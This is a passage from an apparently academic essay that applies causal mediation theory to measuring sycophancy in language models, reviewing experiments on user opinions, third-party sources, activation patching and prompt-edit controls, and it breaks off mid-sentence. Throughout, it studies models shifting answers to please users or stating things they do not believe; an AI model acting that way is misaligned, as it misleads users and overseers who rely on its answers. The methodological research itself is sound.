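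The requirement that forbids influence through approval treats both paths alike, so $T$ needs only one value. The effect of the evidence path is also identifiable, because $T$ stays at its baseline throughout. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out the assumptions for an effect of this form. These assumptions include independence across counterfactual worlds, so the problem from the single-mediator case remains.

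That graph omits a step. A model has to represent the user's opinion before it can use that opinion as evidence or as a reason to agree. If a single internal representation $R$ serves both purposes, the paths are $S \to R \to M \to Y$ and $S \to R \to T \to Y$. Permitting the first and forbidding the second makes $R$ a recanting witness, so prompt experiments can no longer identify the effect. A model might represent the opinion separately for each purpose, but the definition of honesty does not guarantee this.

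Leaving $R$ out of the graph doesn't solve the problem. If the model sometimes overlooks a hesitant remark, its belief and its tendency to please both stay the same in those runs. Whether it overlooks the remark is then a hidden common cause of $M$ and $T$, so their noise terms are not independent, and the criterion no longer guarantees that the effect is identifiable.

Avin and colleagues also prove that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. If we block every arrow out of a variable, we can block the arrows into it instead, because either way only its baseline value has any effect. In the painkiller example, this moves the block from the arrow from painkillers to survival back to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, and then to the arrow from AZT to headaches. In the antibiotics example, the block can move back only to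 the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics, because pneumonia's direct effect on survival has to stay open.

For the lake question, we can forbid influence through approval by blocking $S \to T$, if that arrow exists. If both routes begin with $S \to R$, blocking that arrow also blocks the permitted route. An identifiable effect therefore amounts to giving the remark $S$ different values for different outgoing arrows, which suggests splitting the remark into parts that someone could send separately.

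### Warnings from fairness research

Requirements that apply to every individual are harder to check than requirements on averages. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that observational data cannot determine the quantities that counterfactual fairness depends on when there are mediators between the protected attribute and the decision. This holds even if we know the whole graph and there are no hidden common causes.

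In their example, a company pays men 1 unit more than women for the same performance, while men perform 1 unit worse on average. In one causal model, people keep their talent when we change their sex. Each person would then have earned the same as the other sex, so the company satisfies counterfactual fairness even though it discriminates directly. In another model, talent reverses, so a man who performs 1 unit above the male average would, as a woman, have performed 1 unit below the female average and earned 2 units less. The second model is implausible, but it produces exactly the same data as the first because talent has a symmetric distribution.

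Average effects are easier to identify than effects on individual runs. Under the causal graph that Plečko and Bareinboim use as a standard template, the natural direct and indirect effects for the whole population are identifiable. But the honesty requirements in the previous section apply to every run, with the noise held fixed. If a model answers B in 13.5% of runs without the remark and 56.5% with it, the remark may have changed the answer in between 43% and 70% of runs, depending on how many changed from B to A.

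Some published work does not meet the conditions for identifying even average effects. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examined the census data that two earlier papers, one by Nabi and Shpitser and one by Chiappa and Gillam, used to test their methods. The dataset includes only people who worked more than zero hours and earned above a minimum amount. A woman in the data might not have been included had she been a man, and vice versa, so sex affects who appears in the data as well as what they earn.

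Independent noise is compatible with this selection only if a woman with given characteristics has at most about a 48% chance of being in the dataset. The limit is so low because the data contain about twice as many men as women. But the selection rule includes every woman in the census who meets its criteria, so her chance is 100%. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the experiments lacked the conditions that guarantee path-specific effects can be identified. A company that studied sycophancy using only conversations users had rated could face the same problem, since both the remark and the answer may affect who leaves a rating.

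### Running the same model twice

A language model seems to escape most of these difficulties, because a developer can run the same network on both prompts and knows every equation in it. To obtain $Y(1, M(0))$, the developer would:

1. run the prompt without the remark and save the activations that represent belief;
2. run the prompt with the remark, replace those activations with the saved ones, and let the model answer.

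The developer can compute the nested counterfactual by following a procedure and doesn't need the mediation formula. Experiments that copy activations from one run to another already work this way.

The recanting witness is also less of a problem. Processing a prompt involves no random draws, so the activations that register the user's opinion are the same each time, apart from small rounding differences. The developer can save $R(0)$ and $R(1)$, then pass one value to the part of the network that forms the belief and the other to the part that produces the tendency to please. Because the developer observes both values, they don't need to guess the joint distribution.

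In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) did a version of this with mediators that appear in the text. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, invent 114 people for a census, listing each person's sex, then attributes such as marital status and occupation, and then income. To measure the total effect of sex on income, they changed the sex and had the model regenerate everything after it. To measure the direct effect, they changed the sex but kept the original attributes in between, which gives a nested counterfactual for each invented person. By either measure, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women. The men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing medians would have missed the effect.

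The mediators here are labeled, because the model writes "occupation" next to the occupation, but a network's activations are not. Even if we know every equation in the network, we still don't know which of its billions of numbers represent "belief" or "the wish to please". Identification theorems don't solve this problem, because they start from a graph whose variables someone has already chosen.

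If a researcher misidentifies which parts of the network represent belief, they will get an exact value for the wrong effect. Suppose a remark adds 2 to the log-odds of B entirely through belief, and the network represents belief in two places that contribute equally. A researcher who finds only one of them and holds it fixed will still see the remark add 1 to the log-odds. They will report this as a direct effect, and a model that only states what it believes will look sycophantic.

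### Sampling noise

The remaining difficulty is the randomness in a model's replies. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program, the sampler, draws one. If the sampler always picks the most probable token, running the model on the new prompt gives the counterfactual reply. Otherwise, we have to decide what it means to hold the sampler's randomness fixed while the prompt changes.

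Chatzi and colleagues do this with a method called the Gumbel-max construction. For each possible token $t$ at step $i$, the sampler takes the logarithm of its probability $D_{i,t}$ and adds a random number $U_{i,t}$ from a distribution named after Gumbel. It then chooses the token with the highest total:

$$T_i = \arg\max_t \{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}.$$

This selects each token with the right probability and keeps all the randomness in the numbers $U_{i,t}$. For the counterfactual reply, the sampler uses the new probabilities with the old random numbers. Suppose it drew A when the probabilities were 60% for A and 40% for B. If a change to the prompt raises A to 70%, the sampler will certainly draw A again. In general, the original token can be replaced only by a token whose probability has risen relative to its own. This property is called counterfactual stability.

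Other samplers give the same probabilities for every prompt but different counterfactuals. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues independently proposed the same construction in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). They acknowledge that data cannot settle the choice of sampler, and they justify theirs by its established use in models of human decisions. Chatzi and colleagues note Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

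The choice between reusing the sampler's random numbers and drawing new ones can decide whether a model meets a requirement. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives B a probability of 50% with or without the remark. With reused numbers, the answer never changes and the model satisfies total invariance, but with new ones the answer changes in half of all pairs of runs. If the remark instead raises the probability of B from 13.5% to 56.5%, the answer changes in 43% of pairs with reused numbers and in 55% with new ones.

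*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that new draws are the natural choice. It defines the counterfactual reply as whatever the model might produce if run on the other prompt, and the first reply provides no further information about it. Anyone who can use a model can apply this definition, whereas the Gumbel method requires control over the sampler, which users of the most popular commercial models don't have. Beckers regards reusing the noise as an added preference for similar replies, useful for some purposes and harmful for others. His definition is too demanding for total invariance, though, because any model that answers at random would fail, even if the remark had no effect on its probabilities.

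Reusing noise can also preserve an option's label rather than its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and confronting a lion in another. If a model chose option 2 in the first scene, the Gumbel method makes option 2 more likely in the second, even though the cautious choice there has a different number. The same would happen in a test that swapped the letters assigned to the two lakes. Pona and colleagues propose classifying each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carrying over that meaning instead.

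The choice of noise can affect averages too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that when people compare the replies of more than two models in pairs, the resulting ranking can depend on whether the models share random numbers, even with unlimited samples.

For single-token answers, a developer can avoid the issue by comparing the probabilities the network computes before sampling. This is not enough for a model that reasons in writing first, because each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so the belief depends on the draws. In the earlier example, suppose those draws determine whether the reasoning starts hastily. If the developer reuses them for both prompts, a run that is hasty without the remark is also hasty with it, and the natural direct effect is 0.29. If the developer copies the belief into a run with new draws, haste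 in one run is independent of haste in the other, so cross-world independence holds by construction and the effect is 0.32. Each figure is correct for its way of pairing the runs, so a developer who reports a direct effect should also report how they paired them.

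## The user as a source of evidence and the user as someone to please

A nested counterfactual requires the same remark to be both present and absent, which no prompt can achieve. But a prompt can include part of what the remark conveys and leave out the rest. In 2010, Robins and Richardson built a theory of mediation on this idea by splitting a treatment into components that act along different paths and could, at least in principle, be administered separately. Statisticians now call the effects of these components separable effects.

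### Nicotine-free cigarettes

Robins and colleagues explain the theory with a thought experiment like the one Pearl used to motivate the natural direct effect, but with cigarettes instead of a drug and aspirin. In a trial, some smokers quit and others continue. Let $A$ be 1 for those who continue, $M$ high blood pressure and $Y$ a heart attack. Nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale next year, and we want to compare the number of heart attacks if all smokers switched to them with the number if all smokers quit.

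Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure. People who switch would then be smokers with the blood pressure of non-smokers, so the answer is the natural direct effect, which contains the nested counterfactual $Y(1, M(0))$. Robins and colleagues point out that nobody in this story intervenes on blood pressure. The manufacturer removes the nicotine. If $N$ is exposure to nicotine and $O$ is exposure to everything else in the cigarette, the effect is simply

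$$E[Y(n = 0,\, o = 1)] - E[Y(n = 0,\, o = 0)].$$

Each variable now has one value, and researchers can run the experiment once the new cigarettes exist.

Until then, the trial contains only people with $N = O = 1$ and people with $N = O = 0$. We can still calculate the missing result under two conditions. Removing the other components must not change how common high blood pressure is, and, among people with the same blood pressure, nicotine must make no further difference to heart attacks. Then

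$$E[Y(n = 0,\, o = 1)] = \sum_m E[Y \mid A = 1, M = m]\; P(M = m \mid A = 0),$$

which is the mediation formula again. The formula is now a prediction about a future trial, and the trial could refute it. Even if the conditions fail, as *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) notes, the separable effects remain well defined as long as the interventions on the components are.

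The components need not be physical parts of the treatment. For example, estrogen lowers testosterone but also affects blood clotting. Castration can stand in for the testosterone-lowering component because it doesn't affect clotting. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) allows such substitutes, but requires extra assumptions before their effects can explain how the original treatment works. This matters for prompts because we can't split "I think it's B" into two components and will have to write new sentences instead.

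### Four prompts instead of two

The remark tells the model that someone with a certain reliability asserts B. It also suggests that the person who will judge the answer wants B. The usual test of sycophancy includes both or neither, as the smoking trial does with nicotine and the rest of the cigarette. A fuller experiment would vary them separately:

| | The judge has no preference | The judge wants B |
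|---|---|---|
| Nobody asserts B | The question alone: 13.5% | "I'm hoping you'll say B": 45.5% |
| Someone asserts B | "Someone as reliable as this user says it's B": 30.5% | Both: 56.5% |

The percentages are the second section's invented shares of runs that answer B. They apply here if the assertion affects only belief and the wish affects only the direct path. We needed nested counterfactuals to define two of these numbers, but an experimenter could now measure all four. The differences between neighbouring cells match the direct and indirect effects calculated in the second section. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) calls these differences separable direct and indirect effects and shows that they add up to the total effect in the same two ways.

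The experiment could also settle the case of hasty reasoning, where the mediation formula was wrong but no experiment on the remark and the belief could reveal the error. If the components are separate, the model would answer B in 42.5% of runs with the wish alone, instead of the 45.5% that the formula predicts. Similarly, Robins and colleagues show that the hidden factor in the river blindness example would become detectable if someone opened clinics outside the trial.

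The self-persuading model, whose desire to please distorts its belief, answers B when the prompt includes both the user's assertion and the user's wish, and A when it includes only one or neither. Because its belief depends on both components, we can't calculate the other two answers from the usual two prompts, so we need to run all four.

The cell with only the assertion matters most for honesty. It contains the answer the model would give if the remark served only as evidence. The fourth requirement compares this answer with the answer to the full remark. The cell also shows whether the evidence moved the belief by the right amount.

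### Keeping each component on its own path

These readings depend on what *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) calls isolation conditions, which require each component to act only along its own path. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) questions whether real treatments can often be divided this way. In knee surgery, for example, the quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are obvious components, but both probably affect walking speed. If walking speed is the mediator, then neither component isolates the path that avoids it.

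A user's message has similar problems. A judge who wants B may want it because they know B is correct, so the wish is also evidence. An assertion can also reveal a wish, because people who volunteer an opinion usually like to hear it confirmed. Rewording the prompt won't separate the evidence path from the pleasing path if both run through the same internal representation of the user's opinion. Robins and colleagues prove that, without hidden variables, the two usual arms determine the other two only if no variable depends directly on both components, which is another form of the condition that there be no recanting witness.

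One could reduce the overlap by making the judge's wish uninformative about the correct answer. Suppose the prompt says that the judge drew B from a hat and wins a prize if the model chooses it. The wish then gives the model no reason to change its belief, so any shift toward B is due to pressure. To isolate the effect of the assertion, the prompt could attribute the opinion to someone who will never see the answer and say that the judge has no stake in it. A model may not interpret these prompts as intended, however.

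*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) brings separable effects back to fairness, where they appeal for a similar reason. An employer can't change an applicant's sex, but can change what an application reveals about it.

### A third party as the control

The BASIL framework of Atwell and colleagues covers three of the four cells. A model first states the probability of an outcome $X$ given some evidence $E$, with no one's opinion in the prompt. The researchers then add that a person with a common first name believes $X$ will occur, or replace the name with "I". BASIL has no prompt in which the user wants $X$ without asserting it.

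The questions have no certain answer. Models predict how a negotiation or argument will end after reading part of it, judge whether an action in a story is moral, or judge whether behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country. For the first two tasks, another model wrote the extra evidence. Two annotators rated 77% of it as high quality for the conversations and 92% for the moral stories.

The measure of sycophancy is the further change in log-odds when the opinion becomes the user's own:

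$$LOC_{user} = \ln \frac{\hat P^{user}}{1 - \hat P^{user}} - \ln \frac{\hat P^{third}}{1 - \hat P^{third}}.$$

These are the results when each model stated its probability once:

| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
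| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every figure in the last column is statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. The smallest Llama model more than triples the odds it assigns to an outcome when the user, rather than someone else, believes in it. GPT-4o mini raises them by 8%, and most of its shift toward the user's view also occurs when someone else holds that view.

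We can read the last column as the effect of wanting to please only if the stranger's opinion carries the same evidence as the user's and no pressure. But Atwell and colleagues expect some pressure in the third-party prompt, because a user who reports only one opinion may share it. Subtracting the shift under that prompt would then understate sycophancy.

The error can also go the other way, if the user's opinion is better evidence than a stranger's. GPT-4o mini's extra shift is what we'd expect if strangers were right 60% of the time and users 62%, so a slight difference in reliability could explain all of it. Explaining the smallest Llama model's extra shift this way would require users to be right 83% of the time, which is much harder to believe.

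Other experiments disagree about whose claims count for more. Shapira and colleagues found that models follow an unsupported claim more often when it comes from the user than from an uncredentialed third party. Ma and colleagues found that models corrected their mistakes 7 to 15 percentage points less often when a text was introduced by "I think" as the user's own claim than when the same text was presented as a reference note. Both patterns could be reasonable, since a reference work deserves more trust than a user's recollection. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated expertise hardly mattered, and according to Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), it also found a stronger effect when the opinion was in the first person. If stated expertise hardly matters but first-person wording does, the model's judgment of the user's reliability is a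 poor explanation for the stronger effect.

### When sycophancy reduces error

BASIL also scores each answer against $P^*$, the probability that Bayes' rule derives from the model's own estimates. The score is the change in the typical distance from $P^*$ when the prompt includes the user's opinion:

$$\Delta RMSE = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum (P^* - \hat P^{user})^2} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum (P^* - \hat P^{none})^2}.$$

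$P^*$ takes account of $E$ but not of the opinion, so this score treats even a warranted response to the user as error.

Across the six models, the user's opinion changed the overall error by between −0.03 and +0.06. The changes were larger when Atwell and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the model moved toward the user. In those cases, the error rose by 0.03 to 0.21 if the model had already overreacted to $E$, and fell by 0.09 to 0.36 if it had reacted too little. For example, if a model should say 70% but says 60%, a user's opinion that pushes it to 68% reduces its error.

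The first result could only go in one direction, because a model that is already too high and moves higher must end up further away. The second result is more informative, since the model could have overshot. Atwell and colleagues call it a compensatory distortion, in which social pressure masks a failure to use evidence. A test that measured only the final probability would give a good score to a model whose sycophancy offset its failure to update.

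They also tried to train the problem away in the smallest Llama model. BayesSFT takes the 600 cases in which the model's answer without an opinion came closest to $P^*$, and trains it to give that answer in all three conditions. BayesDPO shows the model two candidate answers and rewards it for preferring the one closer to $P^*$. Both methods reduced the error against Bayes' rule, but the effect on sycophancy is harder to interpret:

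| | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly closed the gap between how much the model followed the user and how much it followed a third party, but largely because the model began to follow third parties. When the researchers instead sampled each probability five times, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after BayesSFT but fell to 0.34 after BayesDPO. The training target is also questionable if opinions are evidence, because it is the same probability whether or not anyone has expressed an opinion.

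### Varying the source, its accuracy and the audience

Shapira and colleagues separated the user's two roles more directly in four frontier models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was correct, using the option that another model rated the most plausible mistake. They then varied whether the claim came from the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

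Models followed credible sources far more often than the user. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. For most models, a user who reported that a tool had returned the answer was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. We would expect this pattern if models treat claims as evidence, but it doesn't show that they give each claim the right weight.

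To test whether models were seeking the user's approval, the researchers kept the user's claim and changed who would see the answer. In one condition the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only a private grader would see it. The claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The models had not ignored the instructions, since they could identify who would receive the answer and used this information in a separate game where it affected their score.

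But in both conditions, the model was told that only factual correctness would count. The experiment therefore varied whether the user was watching, but not whether pleasing the user would raise the model's score. A model that seeks approval only when approval affects its score would show no difference either. The experiment lacked a condition in which the user's satisfaction determined the score.

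Another part of the study comes closer to testing a wish by itself. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, saw prompts such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", which express a desire without asserting that B is true:

| Share of answers changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User gives an opinion | 57% | 51% |
| User expresses a wish | 58% | 74% |
| Opinion, with a warning against being too agreeable | 22% | 48% |
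| Wish, with the same warning | 4% | 42% |

The user's wish influenced answers at least as much as the user's opinion, which is hard to explain by evidence alone. Some of the prompts expressing a wish are close to instructions, so a model may have treated them as such. The warning reduced the influence of wishes more than that of opinions, as one would expect if the two act partly along different paths. The warning also cut Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57% to 36%, so it affected more than sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues did not report this test for the frontier models.

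### Whether deference and updating share a mechanism

The comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 mentioned in the first section also included questions the model had first answered wrongly, for which the user or source suggested the correct answer. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between the user and a source that deserved more trust. It followed credible sources only 6 percentage points more often than users (27% against 21%), while the gap for Sonnet 5 was 20 points (98% against 78%).

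Models may differ in how confident they are in their first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, before and after adding instructions against sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet models that became less likely to follow the user also became less likely to follow credible sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open models, whose activations the researchers also tried altering directly.

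They then looked for a shared mechanism by deleting weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training. For a weight $w$ and a sycophantic reply with loss $\ell$, which is higher the less likely the reply, setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$-w\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

The researchers averaged this over 512 sycophantic replies. Each model has billions of weights. They protected those that mattered for ordinary answers and, from the rest, set to zero the 1,000 whose removal should most discourage sycophancy.

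After the deletion, the share of Llama's answers that changed in response to a user's opinion fell from 57% to 38%. Deleting 1,000 similar weights at random had no effect. General abilities mostly survived, but the model also responded less to reliable sources. When it was wrong and such a source gave the right answer, its log-odds for that answer rose by 6.1 before the deletion and by 2.9 after it. When a user gave the right answer, the increases were 5.9 and 3.0.

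The researchers also repeated the search using only replies that followed reliable sources. Of the weights this search found, 39% were also in the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a search based on recalling facts gave about 1%. Sycophancy and following reliable sources therefore share far more weights than chance would produce, but less than half as many as two searches for sycophancy share. Ma and colleagues found a comparable overlap in four small models. Of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure on one dataset, 32 to 45 were also among the 50 most involved in responding to evidence.

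Kumar and Chopra's results seem to conflict with this. They attributed the same answer either to a source ("According to the verified source, the answer is X") or to a user who claimed to be an expert, then removed the activation pattern associated with each. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. In two other models, each removal also had a larger effect on the matching kind of agreement, while the results for a fourth were unclear.

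Both findings could be right if a model records who made a claim separately but uses the same weights to process claims from different sources. Neither finding shows that the influence runs only through the model's beliefs. The shared weights might encode that someone favours B, which a model needs both to weigh the claim and to please the person. Deleting those weights would weaken both routes, however much each contributes.

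### A fault of weight

Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence warrants. If this explains most factual sycophancy, a requirement that the tendency to please have no effect on the model's answers would miss most of the problem, because a model that only trusts users too much would meet it.

A developer would then need to correct the weight, not just reduce it. The developer could repeat the assertion-only prompt with different track records, as Yang and Yeung's benchmark does for users, and compare each shift in log-odds with the shift that the track record warrants. A credulous model would shift too much when the source is weak, and a stubborn model would shift too little when the source is strong.

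The explanation may not extend beyond factual claims. Deleting the 1,000 weights left Llama's favourable feedback on users' own work almost unchanged (49% before, 50% after) and had no consistent effect on its tendency to validate users' personal judgments. Praise for a bad poem may therefore depend more on the tendency to please, or on something else.

A model that learned to agree because users rewarded it might keep agreeing even when told that no user will see the answer, much as people nod while talking on the telephone. The audience experiment therefore provides evidence against the idea that the model calculates whether agreement will please this particular reader, but it does not rule out a habit of agreeing that the words "I think it's B" trigger automatically.

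Such a habit would violate the isolation condition, because the assertion itself would activate the tendency to please. The habit would then look like a response to evidence in the four-cell experiment. Credible sources influence the model more, so a habit of agreeing with users is probably not the whole explanation, but that habit could have spread during training to anything a prompt asserts. If the habit now changes what the model believes, the model is credulous but honest in the narrow sense, however the habit began. If it changes only the answer, the model is saying something it doesn't believe.

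A better control would give the user and an absent stranger the same stated track record. Shapira and colleagues gave accuracy figures only for independent sources, so their comparison of users with other sources doesn't hold reliability fixed. Yang and Yeung gave such figures for users, and Qwen2.5-7B often deferred even to a user whose reports were random. If a stranger with equally random reports changed far fewer answers, stated reliability could not explain the difference. The model would be giving weight to uninformative reports from anyone if the stranger changed just as many.

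## Whether editing a prompt is a well-defined intervention

In sycophancy experiments, researchers change the words of a prompt and attribute any change in the answers to what the new words express, such as the user's opinion. Replacing one string of tokens with another is a well-defined intervention, but "changing the user's opinion" is not, because many different edits would do it and a model may respond differently to each.

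Suppose the model answers B in 13.5% of runs without an opinion, as before, and in these shares with three ways of suggesting B (the last two are invented here):

| Wording | Share answering B |
|---|---|
| "I think it's B" | 56.5% |
| "It's B, isn't it?" | 70% |
| "Could it be B?" | 25% |

The effect of suggesting B has no single value until we specify how often each wording occurs. If 50% of users choose the first wording, 40% the second and 10% the third, the suggestion raises the share of B answers by 45 percentage points. If the proportions are 20%, 10% and 70%, it raises the share by 22 points.

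Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical treatments. Let $Y(a, k)$ be the outcome for a patient who receives treatment $a$ in version $k$, for example an operation by surgeon $k$. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the condition under which we can ignore the versions:

$$Y(a, k) = Y(a, k') \quad \text{for every patient and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a.$$

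This is called treatment variation irrelevance. In the lake example, $a$ is the opinion and $k$ is the wording.

Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, show how the condition can fail. In their example, a man gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same weight by eating more and does not have a fatal heart attack before 50. The question "What is the effect of gaining 20 kilograms?" is therefore too vague to answer. They add that whether the cause of the weight gain matters depends on the outcome. If we ask how obesity affects an applicant's chance of a job interview, and the employer sees only a résumé and a photograph, it may not matter how the applicant became obese. A language model's input is similarly limited to text, so how a user came to think B matters only if the prompt reveals it. The main source of ambiguity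 is then the prompt's wording.

VanderWeele (2018), in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, calls an intervention well defined if the new state, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, fixes a single outcome or a single distribution of outcomes. An edit can meet this standard for one outcome and fail it for another. For example, a model might answer A under two wordings of the same edit, while its stated probability for A is 90% under one and 55% under the other.

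An intervention can also be ambiguous about what else changes with it. VanderWeele notes that for a town to be ten degrees warmer, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to be different. Similarly, a user who believed B might ask why Malawi is so deep instead of asking which lake is deeper. Adding "I think it's B" to a neutral question holds the question fixed, which is only one of several ways to imagine a user with a different opinion.

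### Three remedies

A compound treatment is a treatment that can be implemented in many ways. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, give "prevention of obesity" as an example. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every prompt edit is a compound treatment because it changes both the variable of interest and the words that express it. They take three remedies from the epidemiological literature: specifying the intervention further, showing that its effect is stable across versions, or estimating its average effect over versions.

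Specifying the edit further makes the claim clear but limits it to the sentence "I think it's B", placed after this question. There is no test for when a specification is detailed enough. Hernán and Robins point out that a study of running needn't say whether people run clockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, but future research could prove the experts wrong.

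Stability across wordings is harder to show for opinions than for most treatments, because some of the variation is warranted. "Could it be B?" expresses less confidence than "I think it's B", so an honest model may well shift less toward B. But "I think it's B" and "In my view it's B" give practically the same evidence. If the model's answers differ systematically between these two, something other than evidence is responsible, though not necessarily sycophancy. Checking stability across wordings that carry equal evidence therefore partly tests the model's honesty as well as the experiment's validity.

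An average effect across versions of a treatment depends on how often each version is used. VanderWeele and Hernán show that an ordinary randomised trial estimates a meaningful average, the effect of assigning the treatment when versions are allocated as they were in the trial. The claim that "treatment is better than control" is always relative to that allocation. Hernán and Robins describe two surgical trials with the same protocol and identical populations. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are matched to surgeons without regard to risk, and many more die. Similarly, two laboratories that both "add a wrong opinion from the user" could report different rates of sycophancy because they allocate versions of that edit differently, even if neither has made a mistake.

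### How much a harmless edit changes

Even an edit that preserves a prompt's meaning can change the model's answer. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens, an approach they regard as a version of the third remedy. They took 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam benchmark, leaving out those where the patient's gender is clinically relevant, and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender edit and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

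The paraphrase has to be about the same size as the edit, because larger rewrites change more answers. When a small Llama model judged whether patients could manage at home, its answers changed in 6% of cases if a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and in 14% if it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens that each gender edit altered and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt by about the same amount. In one 58-token description, the gender edit changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

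They then compared the two edits prompt by prompt. Let $p_i$ be the original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the targeted edit, $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and $d$ a measure of how far apart the model's probabilities for the possible answers are under two prompts. The test asks whether the average of

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

is greater than zero. Because $d$ uses probabilities, it registers a change from 95% to 85%, which a count of changed answers would miss.

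This test overturned some earlier findings. A study of MedPerturb, a set of clinical descriptions, had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models' advice more than human experts' advice. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 descriptions with four edits, three triage questions, five measures of change and two Llama models, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 were significant, all for adding expressive language, such as exclamations, in the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a significant effect. Rerunning the same prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than a rerun did, but only 2 of those 14 still stood out when compared with a paraphrase. Some of that drop may be because the two tests used different statistics.

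The method can still detect real effects. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in two Qwen3 models, an effect far too consistent to be chance. The edit rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies. In the larger model, it changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

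The method estimates the average effect of the researchers' edits relative to the paraphrases they chose. It doesn't isolate the effect of gender itself, which would raise the further question of whether one can intervene on a social category at all, and it doesn't establish whether a model's reliance on gender is appropriate. A non-significant result means that the researchers couldn't distinguish the edit's effect from that of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as proof of no effect, because their medical samples were small and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, making the targeted edit's effect harder to detect.

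The test also compares the size of changes but ignores their direction. Suppose the remark "I think it's B" and a paraphrase each change 14% of answers. If the remark changes them all from A to B, while the paraphrase changes half in each direction, the remark raises the share of B answers by 14 points and the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. A count of changed answers would be the same for both edits. This matters for the reanalysis of the DiscrimEval benchmark. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" decision by 1.00 on average, yet no demographic change passed the test against paraphrases. The test could not show whether the paraphrases had also shifted the answers consistently in one direction.

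Sycophancy shifts answers toward the user's view, so a test for it can use a signed measure. Yang and colleagues used a regression to do this for the biographies. For the lake question, we could compare the share of B answers after the remark with the share after an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "I'm on a train". A second control could mention B without endorsing it, to detect a model that repeats the last letter it read.

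### Opposite nudges and stated certainty

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid comparing a prompt that contains an opinion with one that doesn't. They append one of two opposite nudges to each prompt, such as "It's probably A" and "It's probably not A". Their score is

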